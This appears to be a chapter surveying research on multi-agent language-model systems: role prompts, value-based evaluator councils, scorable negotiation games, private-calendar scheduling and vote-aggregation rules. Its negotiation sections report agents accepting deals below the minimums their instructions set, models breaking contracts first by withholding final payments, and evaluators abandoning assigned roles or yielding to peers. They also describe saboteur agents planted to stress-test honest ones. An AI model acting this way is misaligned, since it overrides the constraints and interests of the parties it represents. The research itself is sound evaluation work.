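Copies of one model given different roles may differ little except in wording, even before they speak to one another. Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, asked models to answer medical exam questions as a student, a resident, an expert and other kinds of doctor. On two of the three exams, the roles changed accuracy by less than 2 points compared with no role or a random sentence. GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert.

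The researchers also identified the internal units in three Qwen models whose activity changed most with the assigned role, switched them off and measured how much accuracy fell. If "resident" and "student" used separate circuits, switching off the student's units should have lowered accuracy more in the student role than in the resident role. The losses were nearly the same. In a sensitivity analysis in the same paper, accuracy on one exam fell by 46 points at settings that elsewhere lowered it by about 5, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the model's internal states were also very similar across roles, especially in the later layers.

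Liang and colleagues conclude that role prompts change style but not reasoning. However, exam questions make other effects hard to detect, because each has one correct answer, which a good resident and a good expert should both choose. A role that defines what counts as a good outcome can more easily change the answer, and the AI Council experiments tested such roles.

### The AI Council

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 deliberations with a system called the AI Council. Half were about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options were intensive support for families, placement outside the home and standard practice with large caseloads. Sela expected intensive support to be the favourite because it offers families the most help. The other half were about expensive housing in cities, and the options were rent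 control, looser building rules and tax-funded public housing.

Each deliberation had two steps, and Sela added a third to some of the analyses:

1. Three agents each argue for one option, criticise the others and answer criticisms.
2. Seven evaluators read the whole debate and rank the options according to the value in their system message. They never see one another's rankings.
3. A stronger model scores how well each evaluator's reasoning reflects its value, and a program weights the rankings by these scores.

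Three of the seven evaluators stood for security, and the other four stood for risk-taking, practicality, performance and simplicity, one each. For each policy question, Sela ran 25 deliberations in which every agent used Mistral-7B and 35 in which the evaluators all used different models, described as having 7 to 9 billion parameters.

#### How concentration works

Sela measures agreement as first-choice concentration. With seven evaluators and three options, it is

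concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

where v is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option. An even split would give each option 7/3 votes, so the formula measures how far the most popular option rises above that. (The formula in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the paper's own list of possible values fits only the unrounded version.)

| Example split | Top option's votes above an even split | Concentration |
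|---|---|---|
| 3–3–1 | 0.67 | 14.3% |
| 4–3–0 | 1.67 | 35.7% |
| 5–2–0 | 2.67 | 57.1% |
| 6–1–0 | 3.67 | 78.6% |
| 7–0–0 | 4.67 | 100% |

A concentration of 22.9% therefore means that the top option got an average of about 3.4 votes out of 7. It is not the top option's share of the votes, which must be at least a third when there are three options.

| Policy question | Measure | One model | Seven models |
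|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| | Average votes for the top option | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Housing | Concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| | Average votes for the top option | 4.5 | 3.4 |

In both cases, using seven models took about one vote in seven away from the leading option. This was enough to change the result on housing, where public housing had won 23 of 25 deliberations with one model but won 12 of 35 with seven, behind rent control with 15. On child welfare, intensive support still won 32 of 35.

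Concentration can be low even when representation is poor. If seven evaluators voted at random, the average concentration would be 28.8%, higher than the 22.9% on housing. The votes were not random, since the practicality evaluator chose public housing in 91% of runs and the performance evaluator chose looser building rules in 74%. But these consistent choices could come from the evaluators' assigned values or from their underlying models.

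#### Different models or better-matched models

Before the experiment, each model answered test prompts, and a program counted words typical of each value, such as "safety" and "proven" for security. These scores guided which role Sela gave each model. The seven-model council therefore differed from the one-model council both in diversity and in how well the models fitted their roles. For example, an evaluator for simplicity may have voted differently because its model already tended to favour simple solutions.

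The choice of model strongly affected how the three security evaluators behaved, even though they had the same assigned value. On child welfare, the one using Gemma2-9B consistently supported established methods, while the one using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often argued from performance instead. The extra disagreement is a success, but it also calls for caution because some of it came from an evaluator that had left its role.

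The comparison is also harder to interpret because the agents that argued for the options used different models in the seven-model condition, so the evaluators read different debates. Mistral-7B was the only model that Sela tested alone, and another single model might have produced more varied votes. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment would have to use the same debates in both conditions, test each model alone and rotate the models through the roles. Sela also leaves open how well a single frontier model would play all seven evaluators.

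#### Weighting by faithfulness

Sela's third step tries to reduce the influence of evaluators that have left their roles. Claude Sonnet 4 reads an evaluator's reasoning and the name and definition of its value, but not its ranking, and gives a coherence score from 0 to 1. An evaluator's first choice normally earns 2 points and its second choice 1, but the program multiplies these points by the score, so a score of 0.6 reduces them to 1.2 and 0.6.

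On child welfare, this weighting lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%. The practicality and simplicity evaluators, which had average scores of about 0.6, mostly supported the favourite, so reducing their weight helped the minority. Concentration rose from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, where the performance and risk-taking evaluators had the highest scores, 0.95 and 0.86, and both usually wanted looser building rules. The weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs.

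Sela calls this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. If some perspectives have better models, a system that rewards good reasoning also rewards those perspectives. In the meeting, engineering could gain more influence than sales just because its agent argues more convincingly from its role. The scores may also favour options that are easy to defend in a value's usual vocabulary. Sela's recommendation to report the results with and without weights is sensible, but it would be better still to give the weakly represented perspective a better model before counting the votes.

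The scores also show how often the system represented a conflict well. Sela lists six pairs of values that ought to clash, such as security and risk-taking. Both sides reasoned faithfully from their values in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing, whether or not they then disagreed. These figures are rough because three of the six pairs involve creativity, which had no evaluator of its own.

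#### Three designs that failed

Before settling on outside scoring, Sela tried to improve the evaluators' judgements by having them reconsider. The idea came from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions after reading anonymous feedback.

- **Criticism from everyone:** Evaluators read summaries of all the other evaluators' critiques. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if no one had originally supported it.
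- **Criticism from an opponent:** Evaluators read only the critique from a value opposed to their own. Even one counterargument often made them give up their position.
- **Self-examination:** Evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked it against their value. In ten test runs, none changed its vote.

According to Sela, small models either keep their position completely or abandon it completely, and they don't consider an argument before rejecting it. The final design therefore keeps the evaluators apart. Sela expects frontier models to weigh arguments better but did not test them in this role.

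Reading the main debate may also have influenced the evaluators. When Sela rewrote the child welfare options to sound more equally attractive, concentration stayed at about 49%, which Sela attributes to the debate. But the models may tend to choose more help for families however the options are worded. Having the evaluators vote before they read the debate would show which explanation is right.

### When agreement is a fault

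Whether agents should end up agreeing depends on the question. The meeting plan either costs more than €6,000 or it doesn't, so agents that disagree about the total should agree once one of them adds up the prices correctly. Whether the day should start at 10:00 or 11:00 depends on whose convenience counts for more. If all the departments' agents quickly agree on 11:00, the system may have hidden the conflict that the organiser wanted to see.

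An agent can keep to its role and still change its position for good reasons. The sales agent might drop its objection to a distant venue because there is a free shuttle bus. If it drops the objection only because two other agents like the venue, it is no longer representing sales. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to look at why the agent changed its position as well as at its final position.

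Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose several measures for this. Their models score how much agents change their positions for stated reasons, whether they move towards others' views, whether one agent dominates, and whether disagreement shrinks gradually. For the last, they divide the largest single-round drop in disagreement by the total drop. If disagreement falls from 1.6 to 0.4 in three equal steps, the result is one third. If it falls all at once, the result is 1, which suggests premature agreement. The full measure also penalises debates in which disagreement repeatedly rises and falls.

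People seem to value these qualities more than agreement itself. When annotators compared pairs of debates on politics and city planning, consensus predicted which debate they preferred only 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. An average of the process measures predicted their preference 70% to 75% of the time.

The researchers also tested 100 exam questions, where agents may converge because they learn from one another, though even a unanimous group can be wrong. When the first majority was wrong, 74% of debates with high process scores reached the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because agents usually have to change their answers to correct a wrong majority, and changing answers for stated reasons helps raise the process score. The result therefore doesn't show that a better process caused all of the extra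 corrections.

In the political debates, groups of different models reduced their disagreement more gradually than groups of identical models. The identical models held more stable final positions and reported a larger gain in satisfaction (0.56 compared with 0.35). If they were satisfied because they had reasoned alike from the start, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the people they represent would be satisfied too.

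## Negotiating over private constraints

In the systems described so far, one designer wrote every system message and could have given all the instructions to a single model instead. But suppose three separate companies plan to hold the one-day meeting together, and each sends its own agent. Each agent's system message may contain facts that its company wants to keep from the others, such as the most it would pay or why it can't travel in May. A single model could receive all three messages only if the companies shared these facts with each other or found a third party they all trusted. Otherwise they need several agents, even if several agents reason no better than one.

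The standard of comparison also changes, to the best plan that a planner with all the private information could find directly. Researchers can measure how close the agents come to that plan and how much private information they reveal while negotiating.

### A game with three companies

The companies have to agree on a city (A1 or A2) and a date (B1 or B2). Each company gives every option a private score, which only its own agent can see. A deal's value to a company is the sum of its scores for the chosen city and date. A company's minimum acceptable score is the lowest total at which it prefers a deal to no deal.

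| Company | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| Y | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 80 |

A deal is feasible if every party whose consent it needs gets at least its minimum. It is efficient if no other deal would give one party more without giving another party less.

| Deal | X | Y | Z | Below their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
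| A1 with B1 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Y and Z |
| A1 with B2 | 70 | 60 | 100 | none |
| A2 with B1 | 60 | 70 | 40 | Z |
| A2 with B2 | 30 | 100 | 90 | X |

Only A1 with B2 is feasible for all three companies, but all four deals are efficient. Even switching from A2 with B1 to A1 with B2, which gives Z 60 more points and X 10 more, leaves Y with 10 fewer. An efficient deal can therefore still be unacceptable to at least one company.

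Now suppose the agents may make at most three offers. X opens with its favourite, A1 with B1, and both Y and Z reject it. Y replies with its own favourite, A2 with B2, and X rejects that. X then gives way on the city and offers A2 with B1, which Y accepts and Z rejects. The talks fail, although A1 with B2, which nobody proposed, would have suited everyone.

No agent made a mistake, since each offered only deals above its own minimum and rejected only deals below it. But Z, whose favourite was the feasible deal, never had a turn to propose. If each company had instead named its preferred city and date, two of the three would have named A1 and two would have named B2. The result depends on what the agents exchange, in what order, and under what voting rule, as well as on how well they reason. If two votes had been enough, A2 with B2 would have passed and left X 25 points below its minimum.

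### Scorable negotiation games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced larger games of this kind to test language models, starting from an exercise used to teach negotiation. In each game, a developer proposes a project such as an airport and negotiates with five other parties, including a funder, environmentalists and opponents of the project. The negotiation covers five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each agent's instructions contain a public description of the game, the agent's own scores and minimum, and a rule against revealing the scores.

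A deal is feasible if at least five of the six parties, including the developer and the funder, reach their minimum. About 55 deals are feasible. The agents take 24 turns in total, each seeing the last six messages, and then the developer's agent makes a final offer. A program checks the offer against everyone's scores, so the other agents can influence the result only by persuading the developer's agent.

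With its best prompt, GPT-4 ended 81% of games with a feasible deal and 33% with a deal acceptable to all six parties. In almost half of the games, the final deal was feasible but left one party below its minimum. The developer's agent proposed a feasible deal at some point in every game, so in the 19% that ended without one, it had moved away from its earlier proposal.

Success depended heavily on the prompt. The best prompt told agents to guess the others' preferences, choose a deal and plan their next moves. When it also told them to calculate their scores for earlier offers and list three candidate deals, success fell to 15%. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, found a much smaller difference with GPT-4o mini (80% against 70%, with ten games per prompt). None of these games ended in a deal that satisfied all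 six parties.

Their replication also casts doubt on how much the talks contributed. They had the developer's agent write a final deal without hearing from the other agents, and in many versions of the game it did about as well as the full negotiation. The public description included names such as "Environmental League" and explained every option, so the agent could guess much of what the others wanted. A test of communication needs private scores that agents can't guess from the public description. Carrasco Pollo and Kapetangeorgis (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* add that the games rank models ambiguously and that their method for detecting leaks of private information is limited.

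Agents can leak their private reasoning through a formatting error. They write their private reasoning and public message in a single reply, separated by tags, and the program forwards the public part. If a model misplaces the tags, the other parties may receive its private reasoning too. García and colleagues found this error in 39% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 46% from Qwen 2.5 7B, but in none from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B or two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. A safer program would send nothing when the tags are missing.

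### Accepting less than the minimum

The 2023 games also included agents that were told to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, and *LLM-Deliberation* (Abdelnabi, 2024) reports that they made agreement less likely. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea in a series of games called TASMAN. Five parties negotiate over five issues, and one party secretly wants the talks to fail. The agents vote on every proposal, and four votes are enough to pass it. A game lasts at most 15 rounds. Every game contains at least one deal that would meet the minimums of all four honest parties, who could pass it without the saboteur.

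Because the agents cast their own votes, they can accept a deal that their own instructions rule out, and many did. The table covers 200 games per model, from before the researchers added any measure of trust.

| Model | Games with agreement (%) | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum (%) | Games with agreement and no such acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5 | 67.8 | 32.0 |
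| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5 | 14.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5 | 0.5 | 94.0 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5 | 45.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 |

(The last column is calculated from the other two. It treats the middle column as a share of agreements, which is the only reading that gives whole numbers of games.)

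GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed most often but was the worst of the six at agreeing within its instructions. Grok agreed less often when it reasoned, but more of its games ended in a deal that no party should have refused. A study that reports only the agreement rate can therefore rank systems in the wrong order, because that rate doesn't measure whether they kept to their own constraints.

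This failure is also easy to prevent. An agent can check a proposal by adding five numbers and comparing the sum with its minimum, and a few lines of code on the party's own side could block any vote that fails this test. The check would reveal nothing to the other parties.

When they reasoned, Gemini and Grok never accepted too little, but more than half of their games ended without a deal. Two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard. These agents rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the proposals that met their minimum, holding out for more until the rounds ran out.

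### Knowing whom to trust

The same parties played 20 games in a row, and Sarker and colleagues had the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game. By the fifth game, the honest agents rated the saboteur lowest in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the rating method. Simply showing agents these ratings during the next game did not reliably increase agreement.

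When the prompt also explained how to use the ratings in proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate rose from 41.5% to between 50.5% and 53.5%. In another set of games, with only one hard bargainer, it rose from 45.5% to between 58.0% and 68.5%. Random ratings with the same explanation brought no reliable gain, so the information in the ratings mattered. To test whether agents lacked information or failed to use it, the researchers took ratings that Grok agents had formed without the explanation and gave them to agents that had it. In the games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, which shows that the original agents' ratings already contained enough information to raise agreement, but those agents had not acted on it.

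A plausible cause in their private reasoning is that some agents predicted the saboteur would vote no and concluded that the proposal would fail whatever they did, although the four honest votes would have passed it. Gemini identified the saboteur most accurately but gained much less from the ratings, so this remedy may not work for every model.

### Contracts of uncertain value

In most real negotiations, the parties have to estimate what each deal is worth to them, rather than read it from a table of scores. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate 11-week catering contracts. The customer privately knows its budget and how much it values each dish. The supplier knows how ingredient prices vary and how often food spoils or gets lost on the way. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine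 pairings, under six sets of conditions.

Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. The researchers calculated each contract's average value if both sides kept to it, and found that 15.1% of the agreed contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal. The harm was concentrated in settings where conditions were hard to predict. Averaged over three contracts, all nine pairings produced a mutual benefit in four of the six settings, but only seven did so in one of the two most uncertain settings and three in the other. The agents also left out clauses for foreseeable problems, such as a reduced payment for a short delivery, unless the prompt suggested them.

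A simple program did better under uncertainty. It begins with a high target, lowers it as the deadline approaches and accepts the other side's latest offer once that offer meets the target:

target = minimum + (opening target − minimum) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here t is the time that has passed, T is the deadline and β sets how early the program makes concessions. With β = 1, the target falls in a straight line. If X in the three-company game used this rule with an opening target of 100, its target would be 77.5 halfway through the talks and 70 after two thirds of the time, when X would accept A1 with B2. Under this rule, the program never accepts a deal that it estimates to be below the minimum and doesn't hold out forever, so it avoids the two faults that the TASMAN agents showed.

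Sajja and colleagues separately tested whether models keep ready-made contracts. Each model dealt with a program that complied for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment once the supplier had delivered everything. The prompts had told the agents only to maximise their own benefit. When the researchers forbade them to break the contract first, or told them that the parties would do business again, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. For a joint meeting, the companies should therefore use each system message to instruct the model to keep the agreement, rather than rely on the agreement itself.

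### What delay costs

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents with a calculated equilibrium, a set of strategies that no rational party would want to change. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The study includes 9,840 negotiations with nine models. In the core set of 2,160, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in agreement, and the contracts achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit.

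However, the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average when the equilibrium strategies would have taken 1.25. To penalize delay, the researchers multiplied each party's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. A profit of 100 agreed in round three is worth 81 at a factor of 0.9, and 16 at a factor of 0.4. Delay alone cost between 21% and 34% of the highest possible joint profit, depending on the factors. Delay and imperfect contract terms together cost 25% to 39%.

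These losses depend on how much each round is assumed to reduce profit. Two agents can exchange offers within seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. If delay doesn't reduce profit, extra rounds may even be worthwhile. The most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the least capable group, and achieved 98.9% of the possible profit against 91.0%. This is only a correlation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both quick and efficient. Still, every offer reveals something about the party that made it, which gives rounds a purpose here that they lack when all the agents have the same facts.

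Nearly all negotiations again ended in agreement, but some agreements broke a party's constraints. All agents had instructions to reject contracts that would lose them money, yet in the least capable group one party accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the catering negotiations, by contrast, newer models still agreed to harmful deals. This is probably because the supply-chain prompt contained the profit formulas and demand figures, so a capable model could calculate whether it would lose money, whereas the catering agents had to forecast 11 weeks of prices, spoilage and payments.

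Even when both sides benefit, one may gain more than the other. The buyer received 40% of the joint profit on average when both sides used the same OpenAI model, 50% with Google's models and 70% with Alibaba's. In negotiations between the three providers' leading models, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A company's share can therefore depend on which model represents it, much as the choice of model affected which side shifted its position in Ko and Geiping's debates.

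### Sharing a calendar without showing it

The three companies will also have to find a time, perhaps without their agents sharing calendars. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one at a time, each involving three of the agents. Some slots are free, some are blocked, and others contain errands that an agent can move for a penalty. The agents discuss each meeting, then separately enter it in their own calendars. A meeting counts as scheduled only if all three chose the same slot and no earlier meeting was disrupted.

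The system message forbids agents from sharing their costs as numbers, so they can only say in words that a slot would be hard to free. For comparison, a solver that sees all the calendars calculates the lowest-cost schedule.

The table shows the results for games in which errands cost 1, 2 or 3 to move. Extra cost is an agent's cost minus its cost in the solver's schedule, averaged over games. Leakage measures how much the other agents learned. An observer starts with a 50% belief that a given slot is taken, and if it correctly becomes 90% sure, the slot adds 0.4 to leakage.

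| Model | Meetings scheduled (%) | Extra cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8 | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5 | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3 | 0.53 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2 | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 0.38 | 15.3 |

The models that revealed more also tended to schedule more meetings. This is only suggestive, since just seven models played in mixed groups, but it makes sense because agents can't find a common slot without learning when the others are free. The link between privacy and cost is weaker. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least and had the lowest extra cost, though that figure leaves out the 23% of meetings it failed to schedule. GPT-5.4 Mini also revealed little but had by far the highest extra cost. In an audit of the messages, it mentioned its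 own costs or constraints in 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners couldn't tell which errands had a high cost to move.

Leakage here covers only whether slots are taken and how hard they are to move. The calendars also contained private descriptions, such as medical appointments, but Zou and colleagues found no case of an agent revealing one. The leakage scores come from asking the agents what they had learned. A separate judge model found more leakage, so the researchers treat the scores as a lower bound.

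Programs without a language model show both ends of the trade-off. In one, every participant sends its exact cost for every slot to the organiser, which picks the lowest-cost common slot. This program scheduled every meeting, with an extra cost of 0.32 and only two messages per meeting. In another, set for maximum privacy, agents revealed nothing measurable and scheduled 48.9% of meetings. The first program isn't a fair comparison with the models, because their instructions forbid sharing all costs. But if three companies don't mind revealing how inconvenient each slot is, they don't need language models to schedule a meeting.

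### Protocols that should reward honesty

Sharing exact costs works only if the agents report them truthfully. A company could exaggerate the cost of every date except its favourite, and the organiser would then pick that date. CalBench assumes nobody does this. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to set rules that make honesty each party's best strategy.

The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 90 to one bidder and 65 to the next. The top bidder pays 65 whether it bids 70 or 90, so bidding lower saves nothing and could lose it the item. Bidding above 90 could win the item at a price higher than its value. Truthful bidding is therefore the best strategy whatever the others bid.

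In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. In 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, the bidder with the highest value always won, as the theory predicts. The winner bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because the next bidder's value was only 65. Against a rival bid of 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the item, and against a rival bid of 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss. The theory proves that honesty is the best strategy, but a given model may not follow it, and a test that records only who wins would not detect this.

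In a second task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other the reverse. If each takes all of the good it prefers, both get 200 points. If they split both goods evenly, both get 150. The even split is feasible but not efficient, since both agents could do better.

When the agents conversed freely, nearly all negotiations ended in agreement, and the average result was 75% to 76% of the possible total, almost exactly what an even split would give. With fixed message formats and a program that checked each message against the rules, every negotiation succeeded and the average rose to 78% with one model and 83% with the other, but this protocol didn't make the agents look for better trades.

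In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao blame this partly on faults in their set-up, including a limit of six rounds and a rule that all three agents had to name exactly the same allocation. The result is therefore weak evidence about negotiation among three parties. The auction results are also limited, because they come from two fairly small models.

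### Negotiating between conflicting values

Private constraints can also be values that aren't represented in a table of scores. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B to negotiate with a copy of itself. One agent might aim to minimise cost and the other to maximise quality, and each had to infer the other's aim from the conversation. The training set combined 25 such pairs of opposing personas with 1,100 dilemmas. When a judge model decided that the agents had agreed on a concrete plan, one of them wrote it up, and a judge scored the text from 0 to 5. The score measured how well the plan expands people's knowledge, power, benevolence and vitality, an aim the researchers call Collective Agency. If the agents didn't agree within seven turns, the reward was zero.

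During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On 100 new conflicts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's final answer to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons that it judged consistently. Against a model trained for the same aim without negotiation, the figure was 68% to 73%. Practice in negotiation therefore seems to have made the answers more concrete and practical, at least as judged by GPT-5.2.

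The researchers didn't measure whether the answers satisfied both values, and they warn that faster agreement may be a sign of premature compromise. The reward makes this a serious possibility, since an agent that abandons its persona can still earn up to 5 points, while one that correctly refuses a bad compromise earns nothing. This kind of training could therefore strengthen agents' tendency to yield to peers.

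In one of the published examples, the agreement leaves a value unprotected. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent represents patient confidentiality, and the other represents justice for the innocent prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession to the authorities, and its answer incorrectly describes this as ensuring the prisoner's release. The client may refuse, so the plan fully respects confidentiality but doesn't guarantee justice. The judge still preferred it as the more realistic answer.

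With private scores, a program could have caught such a gap by comparing the deal with each party's minimum. Values have no agreed minimum, so the nearest equivalent is to give the final text to people who hold each value and ask whether they could accept it. They should judge it without reading the negotiation first, so that the agents' agreement doesn't influence them.

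## Combining separate judgements into one answer

Agents can still disagree after a discussion or negotiation, and in the AI Council the evaluators never exchanged views. In either case, the system needs a decision rule to combine the separate judgements into one answer. Different rules can produce different answers from the same judgements, so the designer has to choose a rule that fits what the agents are judging.

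### The rules in use

| Rule | How it produces an answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each agent votes for one option, and the option with more than half the votes wins (in a plurality vote, the one with the most) | It can overrule the only agent that knows of a problem |
| Ranked vote | Each agent orders the options, and a program adds up their positions | Good rankings elsewhere can make up for a broken constraint |
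| Unanimity | The agents continue until all of them accept one option | Agents may yield to their peers or run out of rounds |
| Veto | Certain agents can each strike out an option | No option may be left |
| Judge or final model | One model reads the judgements and picks or writes the answer | That model's errors and biases decide the result |
| Abstention | If support is too spread out, the program refers the question to a person | People receive questions that the agents had right |

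For the one-day meeting, suppose seven agents compare three venues. Three rank the hall first, the hotel second and the museum third. Two prefer the hotel, then the museum, then the hall, and the last two prefer the museum, then the hotel, then the hall. In a plurality vote the hall wins with three votes, although the other four agents rank it last. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, the hotel wins with 9 points against 6 for each of the others. The hotel would also beat either of the other venues in a direct vote.

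The ranked vote does better here because it uses more of what the agents said, which usually makes it a good rule for preferences. But it can't always satisfy the majority. If three agents rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan wins, a majority prefers another.

Hard constraints need different treatment because a vote can override them. Suppose the hotel cooks everything in butter and only one of the seven agents, the menu agent, has been given the vegan rule. The others could approve the hotel by six votes to one, just as four votes in a five-party negotiation can pass a deal below the fifth party's minimum. A ranked vote may also choose the hotel. If the menu agent was one of the two that ranked the museum first and now ranks the hotel last, the hotel still wins by 8 points to the hall's 7.

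Giving the menu agent a veto would fix this, but vetoes over preferences can rule out every plan. If engineering can veto any plan that starts after 10:00 and human resources any plan that starts before 11:00, no plan is left. The designer should therefore let agents veto only on hard constraints, then hold a ranked vote on the remaining plans. If none remain, the system should report which constraints conflict and let the organiser choose which one to relax.

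A final model could follow the same procedure, but it isn't guaranteed to. In DiscernBench, the weight the final model gave to a lone recommendation depended heavily on the base model, and lone objections were often wrong. An agent that uses its veto should therefore have to name the broken rule and the evidence, so that a program or a person can check them.

### When majorities contradict themselves

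Even when every agent judges every condition, majority voting can produce a contradiction. Suppose three agents check whether a plan is within the cost limit and whether it has step-free access. The plan is acceptable only if it meets both.

| | Cost met? | Access met? | Plan acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

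Each agent is consistent, but the group contradicts itself by finding that the plan meets both conditions and still rejecting it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the usual legal version, in which most judges find that a contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager described this "doctrinal paradox" in 1986, and List and Pettit analysed it mathematically in 2002. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), List and Pettit proved that no procedure with certain natural properties can avoid such contradictions, so replacing the majority with some other threshold is not a general solution.

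*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) formally defines two common ways to avoid this inconsistency. A premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each condition and derives the conclusion from the results, so it accepts the plan. A conclusion-based procedure has the agents vote only on whether the plan is acceptable, so it rejects the plan. Both procedures give consistent results because the agents no longer vote on both the conditions and the conclusion.

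Suppose each of three agents judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about a given condition with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90.

| The plan really | Premise-based vote accepts it | Conclusion-based vote accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| breaks one of them | 9% | 7% |

The premise-based vote accepts more of the good plans and slightly more of the bad ones. The organiser can also see which condition the agents disputed. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents always made the same mistakes, they would be no more accurate than one.

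For the meeting, neither procedure is the best response to the table above. When constraints are hard, a split vote is a reason to recheck the facts before counting votes.

### Voting compared with consensus

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions. As in Becker's experiments, three agents on one Llama 3 model discussed each question in expert roles. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds, wrote separate solutions and then voted:

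- **Simple:** one vote each
- **Ranked:** an order of preference
- **Cumulative:** up to 25 points to divide among the solutions
- **Approval:** a vote for every solution the agent finds acceptable

Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked towards a shared answer and stopped once more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. In a group of three, two agents pass both of the lower thresholds, so those two rules should be identical. Their scores still differed by up to 3.9 points, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

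The table compares average scores, in percent, with those of a single model that reasoned step by step. The voting averages exclude approval voting.

| Task | 8B: single | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: single | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
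| Expert science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

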